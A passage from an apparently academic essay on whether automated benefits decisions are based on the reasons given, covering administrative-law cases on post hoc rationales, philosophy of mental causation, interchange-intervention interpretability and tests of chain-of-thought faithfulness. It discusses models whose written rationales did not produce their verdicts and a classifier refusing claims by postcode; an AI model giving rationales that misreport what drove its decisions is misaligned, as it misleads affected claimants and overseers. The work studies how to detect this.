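| They must have helped to cause it | Yes | Barely | Yes | Probably not |
| They must have caused it, or been ready to if the actual cause had been absent | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| The decider must believe they are a good reason | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |
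| The decider must be disposed to withdraw the refusal without them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The decider must be ready to cite them in its defence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Her savings added a little to the classifier's score, but it would have refused her even if she had none. On a simple causal account, where any contribution counts, the refusal still rests partly on her savings. A causal account therefore has to say how much difference a reason must make.

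The "possibly" depends on why the last model refuses her. Suppose its operators told it to refuse most claims. This instruction is enough to produce a refusal, but without it the model would apply the £16,000 limit correctly. The limit is then in reserve, like the lawyer's proof, and Swain's account might count the refusal as based on it. Yet the same model would refuse a claimant with £10,000 who meets every condition, so having the limit in reserve does not protect her.

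The test in the last row does not distinguish the two models. Under that test, the clerk who refused someone because of her accent and found her savings afterwards is also justified. He is justified under the doxastic account too, as long as he believes that her savings are a good reason. Someone who accepts Lehrer's verdict about knowledge can still think that an office should use the causal or dispositional test, because those tests distinguish a claimant who could win by correcting the facts from one who could not. The dispositional test has to allow for genuine back-up grounds, such as having moved abroad.

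### What American law requires

American administrative law requires government agencies to defend their actions with the reasons they gave when they acted. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let those shares convert into new stock as other preferred shares could. It said it was applying principles that courts had developed for trustees.

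The Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its own experience of reorganisations supported the order. The Court accepted that the Commission might have justified the order by that experience, but the Commission had not relied on it at the time, and the order could not be upheld on grounds the Commission had not used.

The Court looked for the grounds in the Commission's written opinion and did not ask what had moved the commissioners, so its rule did not require decisions to be well-founded. When the case returned in 1947, the Commission had rewritten its rationale and reached the same result, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A cynic could say that the Commission had found better arguments for a decision it had already made. Three dissenting judges had complained in 1943 that the Court was sending the case back only so that the agency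 could change its wording.

The rule does not apply to everyone who makes legal decisions. The Supreme Court noted in its 1943 opinion that an appeal court must uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. Agencies are different because Congress gave them certain policy judgments to make, and a court that supplied its own grounds would be making those judgments itself. This explanation is weak for the savings limit, which leaves the official nothing to choose. It is much stronger where the law asks for discretion, because an argument someone else thought of later cannot replace a judgment the official never made.

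In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017 the acting head of the department ended the programme on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor issued a memorandum adding policy reasons, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone. The Court refused to consider the added reasons. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision.

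### Contrived reasons

The census case came closer to requiring a causal link. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the census. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the Supreme Court found that the evidence supported his choice and that he had explained it reasonably. A different majority still sent the decision back to his department, because the reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

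The department's internal papers showed that Ross started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Officials first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped write the request. The Department of Justice then declined to discuss other ways of getting the information it said it needed.

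In the terms used here, this was a supported decision with a post hoc rationale, and the Court refused to accept it. It said that if judges accepted invented reasons, the duty to give reasons would lose its purpose. The ruling is a problem for anyone who thinks that only the quality of the stated reasons matters in law.

But the Court did not require the stated reason to be the main one, or even to have made a difference. It said officials may also have unstated reasons, including political ones, and may take office already wanting a particular result. An official who would have done the same without the stated reason can therefore still win, if that reason played some genuine part. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He thought an agency's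 records would rarely, if ever, prove that a stated reason had played no part.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) helps explain why such proof is rare. The Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order setting charges at the Kansas City stockyards, and its opponents questioned him about how he reached it, including how closely he had studied the record. The Supreme Court said he should not have had to answer these questions, just as a judge may not be cross-examined by the losing party about how she reached her judgment. Courts may look into an official's thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

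### Late reasons in England and actual procedures in Europe

English courts are also suspicious of reasons offered after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family had left Greece and applied to the council as homeless. The council refused them, writing that it was not satisfied that they had suffered the harassment they described. When they challenged the refusal, a housing officer gave the court a different reason, that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal refused to uphold the decision on that basis. Officials may submit evidence to clarify their original reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct them, but they should not generally replace them.

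The officer may have been telling the truth, in which case the later reason had led to the refusal and the letter was wrong. On a causal account, the refusal should then be judged by the later reason, but the court held the council to the reason in its letter. Part of the explanation is practical, since a court cannot easily tell a real reason given late from an invented one. The family had also prepared their challenge to answer the reason in the letter.

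In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different question, which was what people must be told about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Under EU data protection law, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the customer's data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

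This rule comes closer than the others to demanding the causes of a decision, but it gives a right to an explanation, not a justification. If an office in an EU country used the postcode classifier, a letter citing the savings limit would give a good reason for the refusal but break this rule. A letter that truthfully described the weight on the postcode could satisfy the rule without justifying the refusal, although it would give the claimant strong grounds for a complaint under other laws.

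The American and English cases mostly require officials to give their reasons at the time and not to make them up. This is much weaker than requiring proof that the reasons caused the decision. A language model's paragraph would easily meet the timing requirement, because the model produces it with the verdict. The rule against contrived reasons would be harder to apply, because a model leaves no emails that could show a search for the best rationale.

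However, the reasons for not questioning officials about their thinking hardly apply to software. Questioning a minister takes up his time, discourages frank discussion and strains relations between courts and government. Rerunning a claimant's file with £10,000 in place of £18,000 does none of these things, although a supplier might object that its model is a trade secret. A court that declined to examine how a model works because of *Morgan* would be applying to software a protection that the Supreme Court designed for people.

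### Which purposes need a causal link

The example of the judge with the cards shows that a good reason can justify an outcome without having caused it. But whether the decider was justified in reaching that outcome depends on what the decider relied on. How much the decider's justification matters to an office or a court depends on why it wants reasons.

A single decision can be *correct* even if the reason that justifies it did not cause it. The refusal at £18,000 is correct however it came about, and anyone can check it against the limit and a bank statement. A causal link is useful for decisions that nobody checks, because a reason that determined the decision in one case is likely to do so in the next. A good record of results can also support confidence in unchecked decisions, but only if the past cases were varied enough, and the ordinary cases in Steging and colleagues' experiments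 were not.

*Respect* requires an office not to deceive a claimant, so the office should not present a reason as the basis for refusing her claim unless that was the basis. Even without a causal link between the reason and the decision, the office could avoid deceiving her by saying that its letter defends the decision and does not report how the office reached it. Respect also requires the office to listen to her, so her evidence must be able to change the result. Critics such as Tasioulas go further and say that a judge should have reached the decision because it accords with the law. That plainly requires a causal link. But an argument about causation cannot show that officials owe people decisions made this way, and the two sides still disagree about whether they do.

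To provide *guidance*, a reason must govern later decisions, but it need not have caused the one already made. A judge might reach a result on a hunch and then publish a reason for it. If later courts apply that reason, people can plan by it, whatever moved the first judge. If an office refuses someone for exactly the reason it gives but drops that reason a week later, people can't use it to predict how the office will treat them. A model's rationale can guide claimants only if the model will decide their cases in line with it.

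Accountability requires a causal link between reason and decision for some purposes but not for others. In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), Eidelson, one of the lawyers who opposed the government in the DACA case, argues that the recent American decisions force administrations to face the political consequences of their choices. An administration that says the law left it no option can avoid blame for a policy it wanted. If it instead gives a policy reason as its own, voters can punish it for that reason whether or not the reason caused the decision. This kind of accountability only requires someone to stand behind the reason publicly, which a person at the benefits office could do for a model's refusal.

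But finding misconduct requires knowing what produced the decision. A bribe, a hidden political aim or a weight on a postcode will not appear in the stated reasons, however good they are. An office that read only its model's written reasons might never discover that the model was refusing people because of where they lived. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the explanations AI systems give to the people they affect are good at strengthening the decision-maker's authority but poor at serving the other legal purposes of giving reasons, most of which work by restraining a human decision-maker. They consider this dangerous because such explanations can manipulate people.

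## Can reasons be causes in brains and in networks?

An office can find out whether a reason produced a decision only if reasons can produce decisions. A second version of the parity argument casts doubt on whether they can, in people as well as machines. When the clerk refuses a claimant with £18,000, the cells in his brain fire because of chemistry and electricity, and none of them applies the savings limit. So if a network cannot decide for reasons because it runs on statistics, a person cannot either, because he runs on neurons.

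This argument differs from the worry that people misreport their reasons, because it applies even to a clerk with perfect insight into his own mind. His brain would still be made of cells that have no concept of benefits. Ebrahimi Afrouzi repeats that such an argument would undermine human courts without justifying machine ones, but he also thinks it is mistaken and gives two replies.

### Which level to compare

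His first reply is that the argument compares the wrong things. A computer also has a physical level, and the electrical activity in its circuits corresponds to neurons firing. The circuits give rise to statistical processing, just as a brain gives rise to thinking. The statistical processing should therefore be compared with the clerk's reasoning, which appeals to norms, and not with his neurons.

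He is right that the argument is too hasty. A clerk may be following a rule even if no single neuron responds to it, just as the benefits guidance refers to savings even though none of its individual characters does.

But the reply assumes that statistics is the highest level at which a network can be described, and there could be a higher one. The currents in the circuits carry out multiplications, which might together amount to comparing someone's savings with £16,000. The postcode classifier makes no such comparison, but a larger network might. Brains may also have a statistical level. Some neuroscientists describe groups of neurons as adding up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and nobody concludes from this that people don't reason. So the first reply defeats the argument from neurons, but it doesn't show that networks lack reasons.

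### Do algorithms reduce to circuits?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's second reply is that human reasoning depends on brain activity but does not reduce to it, whereas algorithms do reduce to the electronics of a computer. He calls the claim about human reasoning a widespread consensus. In his view, justification occurs at the level of conscious reasoning, so neural activity is irrelevant to it.

The best-known argument for the first half comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in the 1960s that creatures with very different nervous systems could share a mental state such as pain. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. If Putnam is right, pain cannot be the same thing as one kind of neural activity. The argument applies at least as well to algorithms. A silicon chip, a set of mechanical relays or a person with a pencil can all compare a number with 16,000. *How Causal Abstraction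 Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard procedure for training networks, which programmers can implement in many ways. So if multiple realisability means that beliefs don't reduce to neurons, algorithms shouldn't reduce to circuits either.

In a footnote, Ebrahimi Afrouzi appeals instead to Dennett's Martian, who can track every particle in a person and still have no conception of beliefs or hopes, but who supposedly sees a computer's algorithm in every detail. This seems wrong. A Martian who followed only the electrons in a chess computer could predict its currents perfectly without knowing that chess exists. Dennett himself often used chess computers to show why people need a level of description above physics.

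Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that engineers can explain how circuits carry out a program, while nobody can explain how neurons produce a judgment. That is true of programs that people write, but engineers can trace every multiplication in a trained network and still be unable to say what the multiplications achieve. He could also base the difference on consciousness, but then he would have to give up his claim, made elsewhere, that his argument would still hold if AI systems became conscious.

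### Kim's exclusion argument

There is a further problem with relying on irreducibility. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued over several decades that if mental states do not reduce to physical ones, they cannot cause anything physical. Let *M* be the clerk's recognition that the claimant is over the limit, *N* the state of his brain on which *M* depends, and *P* the movement of his fingers as he types "Refused". The argument then goes as follows:

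1. *M* depends on *N*, so the clerk's thought could not have been different without some difference in his brain.
2. *M* is nevertheless distinct from *N* and does not reduce to it.
3. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So *N*, or something like it, is enough to bring about *P*.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in cases of overdetermination, such as a victim whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
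5. People's actions are not all overdetermined in this way.
6. So *N* causes *P*, and *M* does not.

If this is right, the clerk's recognition accompanies his refusal but does not help cause it. On a causal account of basing, no human decision, including his refusal, would be well-founded.

Kim did not want to conclude that thoughts are powerless. He rejected the second step for beliefs and intentions, which he thought could be defined by their effects. On this view, if a certain brain state leads the clerk to refuse people with too much money, that state *is* his recognition that they are over the limit. Kim thought only the felt quality of experience could not be defined this way.

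On Kim's view, things that reduce to the physical keep their causal powers and the rest lose them. So if algorithms reduce and human reasoning does not, algorithms can cause decisions but human reasoning can't. To keep his second reply, Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs to explain how irreducible reasons can have effects.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson's 1963 paper argued that reasons are causes, and "Mental Events" (1970) tried to explain how they could be. He accepted three claims that seem to conflict: mental events cause physical events, a strict law covers every case of causation, and no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He held the third partly because we decide what people believe by making the best overall sense of them, and physics has no such standard.

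Davidson reconciled the three by saying that every mental event is also a physical event. The clerk's recognition is an event in his brain that causes his fingers to move. It falls under a strict law when described in physical terms but not when described as a recognition, which is why Davidson called the view *anomalous monism*.

Critics, including Kim, objected that this makes the event a cause without showing that its being a reason matters to the effect. In Ernest Sosa's example, a loud gunshot kills someone, but its loudness has nothing to do with the death. Likewise, the event in the clerk's brain might cause the refusal entirely because of its electrical properties, while its being about savings makes no difference. Davidson answered that events have their effects however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which of their properties were responsible. But a claimant who asks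 whether her savings mattered wants to know whether the event caused the refusal because it was about savings.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992) has a more helpful example. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. Reasoning like Kim's would suggest that the triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so its being red contributed nothing. But Sophie would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo says that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect required and leaving out the rest. By that standard, the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause of her peck than its being scarlet.

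James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a general theory that fits this verdict. On his *interventionist* account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided that whatever changes the first does not affect the second by some other route. In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea against Kim. They said a cause makes the difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the cause present and would not occur without it. Red passes both parts of this test, but scarlet fails the second, because a triangle that wasn't scarlet might easily have been another shade of red, so the effect could still have occurred.

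The clerk's exact brain state, *N*, is like scarlet. If one cell had fired a thousandth of a second later, he would still have seen that the claimant was over the limit and refused her. If he had not seen this, he would have paid her. So his recognition made the difference, and *N* did not. List and Menzies conclude that a higher-level cause can sometimes exclude a lower-level one, which reverses Kim's result. But if the clerk's decision had depended on the precise timing of that one cell, *N* would have made the difference.

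Kim's supporters can answer that making a difference to an effect is not the same as *producing* it, and that the neurons alone still produce it. Michael Baumgartner raised a more technical objection. A clean experiment on *M* should hold other possible causes fixed, but nobody can change *M* while holding *N* fixed, because *M* depends on *N*. Woodward replied that the experiment should not have to hold fixed whatever the cause consists of. This seems reasonable. Nobody could change a scarlet triangle to green while keeping it scarlet, but that is no reason to doubt that Sophie pecked because it was red.

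The same argument can apply to a network. Suppose a language model receives the claimant's savings as "£18,000" in one file and "eighteen thousand pounds" in another, so that its internal numbers differ. If the model refuses her both times, and would pay her whenever the internal numbers encoded an amount below the limit, then her being over the limit, rather than the exact internal numbers, made the difference to the decision. A critic who uses this argument to defend the claim that the clerk has reasons against objections from neuroscience cannot then say that a network has no reasons merely because it does arithmetic. Whether a given network works like this is still an open question, though the postcode classifier plainly does not.

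### Explaining machines by beliefs and goals

We may not need to settle these questions to judge a machine's decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) uses Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. He argues that such an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it reliably predicts what the system will do.

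Zerilli's main example is a network that uses 80 pieces of information to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Listing its weights would help nobody. But suppose it behaves as if it believed that anyone over 21 with an offence seriousness score above 8 is high-risk. A lawyer could use that statement to predict the network's results and argue about whether they are fair. Such summaries can be surprisingly short. Zerilli cites a finding by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of a real American tool that used 137 pieces of information.

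He accepts that a summary is sometimes not enough. One system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. A doctor who knows that the system "believes" this still doesn't know whether to act on it. The pattern probably arises because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, and the doctor would need to know that before sending any of them home.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that the intentional stance also fits a thermostat. People can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and believes the room is cold, but this is no evidence that it has wants or beliefs. Zerilli can largely agree, since he says only that something in the machine plays the same part in prediction that beliefs play for people. Dennett saw little point in separating literal from metaphorical uses of words like "want" and "believe", so it is doubtful that his view supports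 Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection.

The objection is stronger when we ask what a decision was based on. Zerilli allows that an explanation citing race could be valuable even if a model used only criminal history and age, as long as race predicted its scores. So an explanation can pass his test and still name the wrong cause. If nearly everyone in one district were over the savings limit, the explanation "it believes that people over the limit are not entitled" would predict most of the postcode classifier's refusals. People also attribute beliefs to the clerk largely because doing so predicts his actions, so the thermostat objection weakens the everyday evidence about him too.

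### Copying a state from one case to another

With a network, researchers can look for the cause directly. One simple technique is a *probe*, a small program that learns to read some fact, such as whether savings exceed the limit, from the numbers inside a network. But the fact might be there without the network using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for testing whether the network uses it. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out, then look for places in the network that might hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They copy the contents of one of these places from one case into another, a step called an *interchange intervention*, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

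Their example is a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two, store the result somewhere, and then add the third. To test this, they run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save the contents of the place where they think the result is stored, which should hold 9. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite that place with the saved contents. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

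The same test works for the savings limit. Suppose a network decides claims using two conditions, that savings must not exceed £16,000 and that the claimant must not have moved abroad. The proposed algorithm computes an intermediate result, *S*:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if savings} > £16{,}000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm refuses the claim if *S* = 1 or the claimant lives abroad, and pays it otherwise. The tester picks a place in the network, *L*, that might hold *S*. She runs the network on a donor with £18,000 and saves the contents of *L*. Then she runs it on a recipient with £10,000 who lives in Britain, and overwrites *L* with the saved contents. The recipient's file still shows £10,000, but *S* should now be 1, so the algorithm predicts a refusal.

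One pair proves little, so the tester tries several. The table shows invented results for two networks.

| Recipient | Donor | Algorithm predicts | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000, Britain | £18,000, Britain | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| £18,000, Britain | £10,000, Britain | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| £10,000, Britain | £16,100, Britain | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| £10,000, Britain | £12,000, abroad | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
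| £10,000, abroad | £9,000, Britain | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| **Score** | | | **4 out of 5 (80%)** | **3 out of 5 (60%)** |

The score is the share of pairs in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Network A fails only on the donor with £16,100, because its internal state switches at about £16,500 instead of £16,000. It has something close to *S*, with a slightly wrong threshold. Network B decides every ordinary claim correctly, but the place the tester chose holds the final verdict rather than the result about savings. When she copies from a donor abroad, she therefore copies the donor's refusal too. Without the last two pairs, Network B would have scored 100%. Its low score is evidence only against *S* being in the place she tested, since *S* might be somewhere earlier in the network.

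The postcode classifier fails the test whichever part of it is tested. The obvious part to try is the amount that savings add to its score. Copying that amount from a claimant with £10,000 in savings to one with £18,000 in the same district barely lowers the score, and the program still refuses the claim, although the algorithm predicts payment.

Researchers have found differences of this kind. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer to all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25% (26 out of 32) on interchange interventions. After further training on the interventions themselves, it scores 100% and still gives the same four answers. Two networks can therefore behave identically but work differently inside. The result also suggests that developers could train a network to use an intermediate result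 like *S*.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested whether larger networks could decide if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test used sentences like "every baker eats no bread". A network built on the language model BERT got 88% right on a hard test, and its internal states partly matched the steps of a logical method for solving the problem. A simpler network got 46% right, and its internal states showed no such match.

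Networks rarely keep a result in a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to results that many neurons hold jointly. It first *rotates* the network's internal numbers, describing them along new axes, as a map-reader might measure distance to the north-east instead of north and east separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Only a rotation revealed the result for one pair, because no group of neurons held it.

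### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a simple change of description. If researchers allow more complicated ones, the method's results can become meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm is unrestricted, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that the network never loses information about its input, that every possible output remains reachable from each layer, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

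One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Using a complicated mapping, they matched a sensible algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the match scored 100%. The mapping itself had learned to do the task. Someone could use the same method to "find" the savings limit in a network that had never been trained on benefits claims.

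Philosophers had encountered this problem before. John Searle argued that if we define "running a program" loosely enough, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of its molecules must correspond to the program.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the mathematical result and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that can be matched to it in this way, but they deny that all these matches *explain* what it does. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a network really compares savings with a limit, the match should still hold when a bank statement is in euros or gives the amount in words. There is no reason to expect an artificial match to carry over. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in their experiments, where a mapping trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names.

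Another reply is to permit only simple mappings, such as rotations and other linear ones. With these, a good match in the sentence task appeared only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues advise this restriction when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly, but they say they cannot give a principled argument for it in general.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings can indicate causes that aren't there. The researchers tested a small language model for the absurd rule that a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". No competent model follows this rule, but they obtained strong results for it. Some of the model's internal numbers distinguished men from women, and others controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The mapping combined the two, so copying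 "woman" from one sentence to another also pushed the verb towards the plural.

This could easily happen in a benefits office. A network might encode the fact that a claimant's savings are over the limit without using it, while her postcode makes refusal more likely. A mapping that combined the encodings of her savings and her postcode would make her savings look like the cause of a refusal.

Further tests can help check whether an interchange result is genuine. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an apparent "carry the one" step in a model that added two-digit numbers. Copying in that step from a sum without a carry could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the part of the model's internal state that supposedly held the carry, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model hardly needed that part, since models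 can sometimes compensate for a deletion. They conclude that passing an interchange test is necessary for a genuine finding but not sufficient. A tester who found *S* in a benefits network should therefore also try new kinds of file, run the same search on an untrained network, and see whether deleting *S* makes the real one worse at applying the limit.

### From a fact to a norm

If a network passes all these checks, its refusals depend on a state that registers whether savings exceed £16,000, and correcting the claimant's savings would change the result for the right reason. That would be good evidence that her savings have a causal effect on the decision, and much better evidence than a high rate of correct decisions. It would also be hard to keep saying that the network decides *only* on correlations.

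But a system can respond to a fact without being guided by a norm. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A thermostat meets all three. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, the bending switches the heating on or off, and a candle held near the strip makes it register a warm room when the room is cold. Finding *S* might show only that the network responds to savings as a thermostat responds to temperature, though in a much more elaborate way.

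The third condition also brings back a problem from Kripke's paradox, which is how to tell a mistake in following one rule from the correct use of a stranger one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler rule may be the better explanation if the wider system treats departures from it as errors and tends to correct them. The limit would then be the network's rule partly because of the office's appeals and retraining, which are outside the network.

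A tester could look for the limit as well as the fact. She could give the network one file with guidance that sets the limit at £16,000 and another with guidance that sets it at £20,000, and copy the state that holds the limit from the second to the first. The network should then pay a claimant with £18,000. If it does, that would show that the rule in the guidance affects the decision. But this may not be enough to make the rule the network's reason, because turning a thermostat's dial also changes the temperature at which the heating comes on.

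The dial responds in the same way no matter who turns it. A clerk who found a note in a claimant's file saying "the limit is now £20,000" would ignore it unless it came from someone with the authority to change the limit. A network that changed its decisions for official guidance but not for a forged note would be responding to something about the rule's authority, and a tester could look for the internal state responsible. This is closer to treating the limit as binding, and it seems to meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low bar, since he accepts a clerk who applies rules mechanically.

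Stricter critics would still require a commitment to the law and the ability to answer for decisions. The network might have neither, and no experiment on its internal states could supply them. It would also pass such an experiment if the rule were cruel, so passing could not show that a refusal was justified.

In practice, the method also works only for reasons that testers can define precisely. They can define *S* because the savings limit is a number, but nobody can write a similar definition of "not credible because of inconsistencies", so testers would not know what result to predict after copying a state. For rules like the savings limit, though, an office could learn more about the basis for a network's decision than for the clerk's, since nobody can copy a thought from one clerk to another.

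Even then, the test would cover only the verdict. A language model could refuse a claim because of *S* and write its paragraph of reasons based on something else.

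## Do the reasons that models state affect what they decide?

A tester can trace a refusal to the claimant's savings without knowing whether the model's paragraph about savings affected the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that AI systems decide on the basis of correlations, whatever text they produce, and Tasioulas worries about justifications that played no causal part in a decision. At its extreme, this view implies that a model's rationale cannot be causally connected to its verdict. Whether that is true depends partly on when the model writes the rationale.

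An explanation that the model writes after its verdict comes too late to affect that verdict, so the extreme view is right in that case. The savings that the explanation cites may still have affected the verdict.

Other models write the rationale first. Many current systems are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, because the written steps feed back into the reasoning that follows.

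Finally, someone may ask a model why it made an earlier decision, perhaps weeks later in a new conversation. The answer cannot have caused the decision, so the only question is whether the answer is accurate.

### How written reasons can produce a verdict

If a model writes "she has £18,000, which is above the limit" before giving a verdict, it computes the verdict from that sentence as well as from the guidance and the file. Changing the sentence may therefore change the verdict.

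Models sometimes need the reasoning they write out. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. Suppose a claimant has £9,400 in one account, £5,250 in another and half of a joint account containing £4,100. A model might not reliably add these up internally. But if it writes down £2,050 for her share of the joint account and then a total of £16,700, it only has to compare the total with the £16,000 limit.

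Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They gave a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences. They cut a solution off just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. If the final answers differed between the two sets, the sentence had affected the answer. They ignored continuations in which the model wrote a similar sentence again.

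To compare the two sets, they used a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that reach answer *a* without the sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it. Suppose there are two answers, and the model gets the right one 40% of the time without a certain sentence and 75% with it. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.75) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.25), or about 0.27. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

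The most important sentences were usually those that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model reached this answer after a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal instead.

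Sentences that set out a plan changed the outcome more than sentences that did calculations, because once the model had chosen a plan, it would often have done the same calculation anyway. Calculations did have the largest effect in a simpler test, in which Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer.

This was a small study, and the researchers deliberately chose problems whose outcome was uncertain. Still, a single clear case refutes the claim that no causal link is possible, and these solutions contained many. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could accept this and say that the sentences influence the answer only through learned correlations. He would then be objecting to the kind of basis the model has, and could no longer support that objection by saying that the text has no effect.

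### Measuring the influence of a rationale

A rationale that comes first may still be idle, because the model may settle on a refusal as soon as it has read the claimant's file. A simple way to check is to cut or alter the rationale and count how often the verdict changes:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{verdicts that change}}{\text{verdicts tested}}$$

Some verdicts will change even if the tester alters nothing, because the software picks tokens partly at random. She should therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change in an unaltered rerun from the share that change after her alteration. The table gives invented results for three models that each refused the same 20 claimants, all of whom had £18,000 in savings. Each model wrote a paragraph about the savings limit before its verdict.

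| What the tester does | Model A: verdicts changed | Model B: verdicts changed | Model C: verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the verdict with nothing altered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the rationale and asks for a verdict at once | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes £18,000 to £10,000 in the rationale only | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes £18,000 to £10,000 in the file and starts again | 20 | 20 | 1 |

For Model A, deleting the rationale changes 45% of verdicts, 40 percentage points more than a plain rerun. Altering the figure in the rationale changes 80%, or 75 points more. The results differ because Model A can sometimes work out the answer again from the file when the rationale is missing, but usually follows the rationale when the two conflict. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes this distinction. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short to test whether a model needed it,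 whereas the newer paper inserts errors to test whether the reasoning constrains what comes next.

The paragraphs from Models B and C had almost equally little effect on the decisions, but Model B's is faithful, because the claimant's savings did determine its verdict. Model B would have paid all of these claimants if their savings had been £10,000, whereas Model C would still have refused nearly all of them. A rationale can therefore be true without having affected the decision, so a tester has to change the claimant's file as well as the rationale's text to check for both.

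A high score isn't necessarily good, either. A wrong number in its own notes leads Model A to pay 16 people who have £18,000. A careful clerk would notice that his notes didn't match the file, and would check. A model that did the same would score low on the third row of the table.

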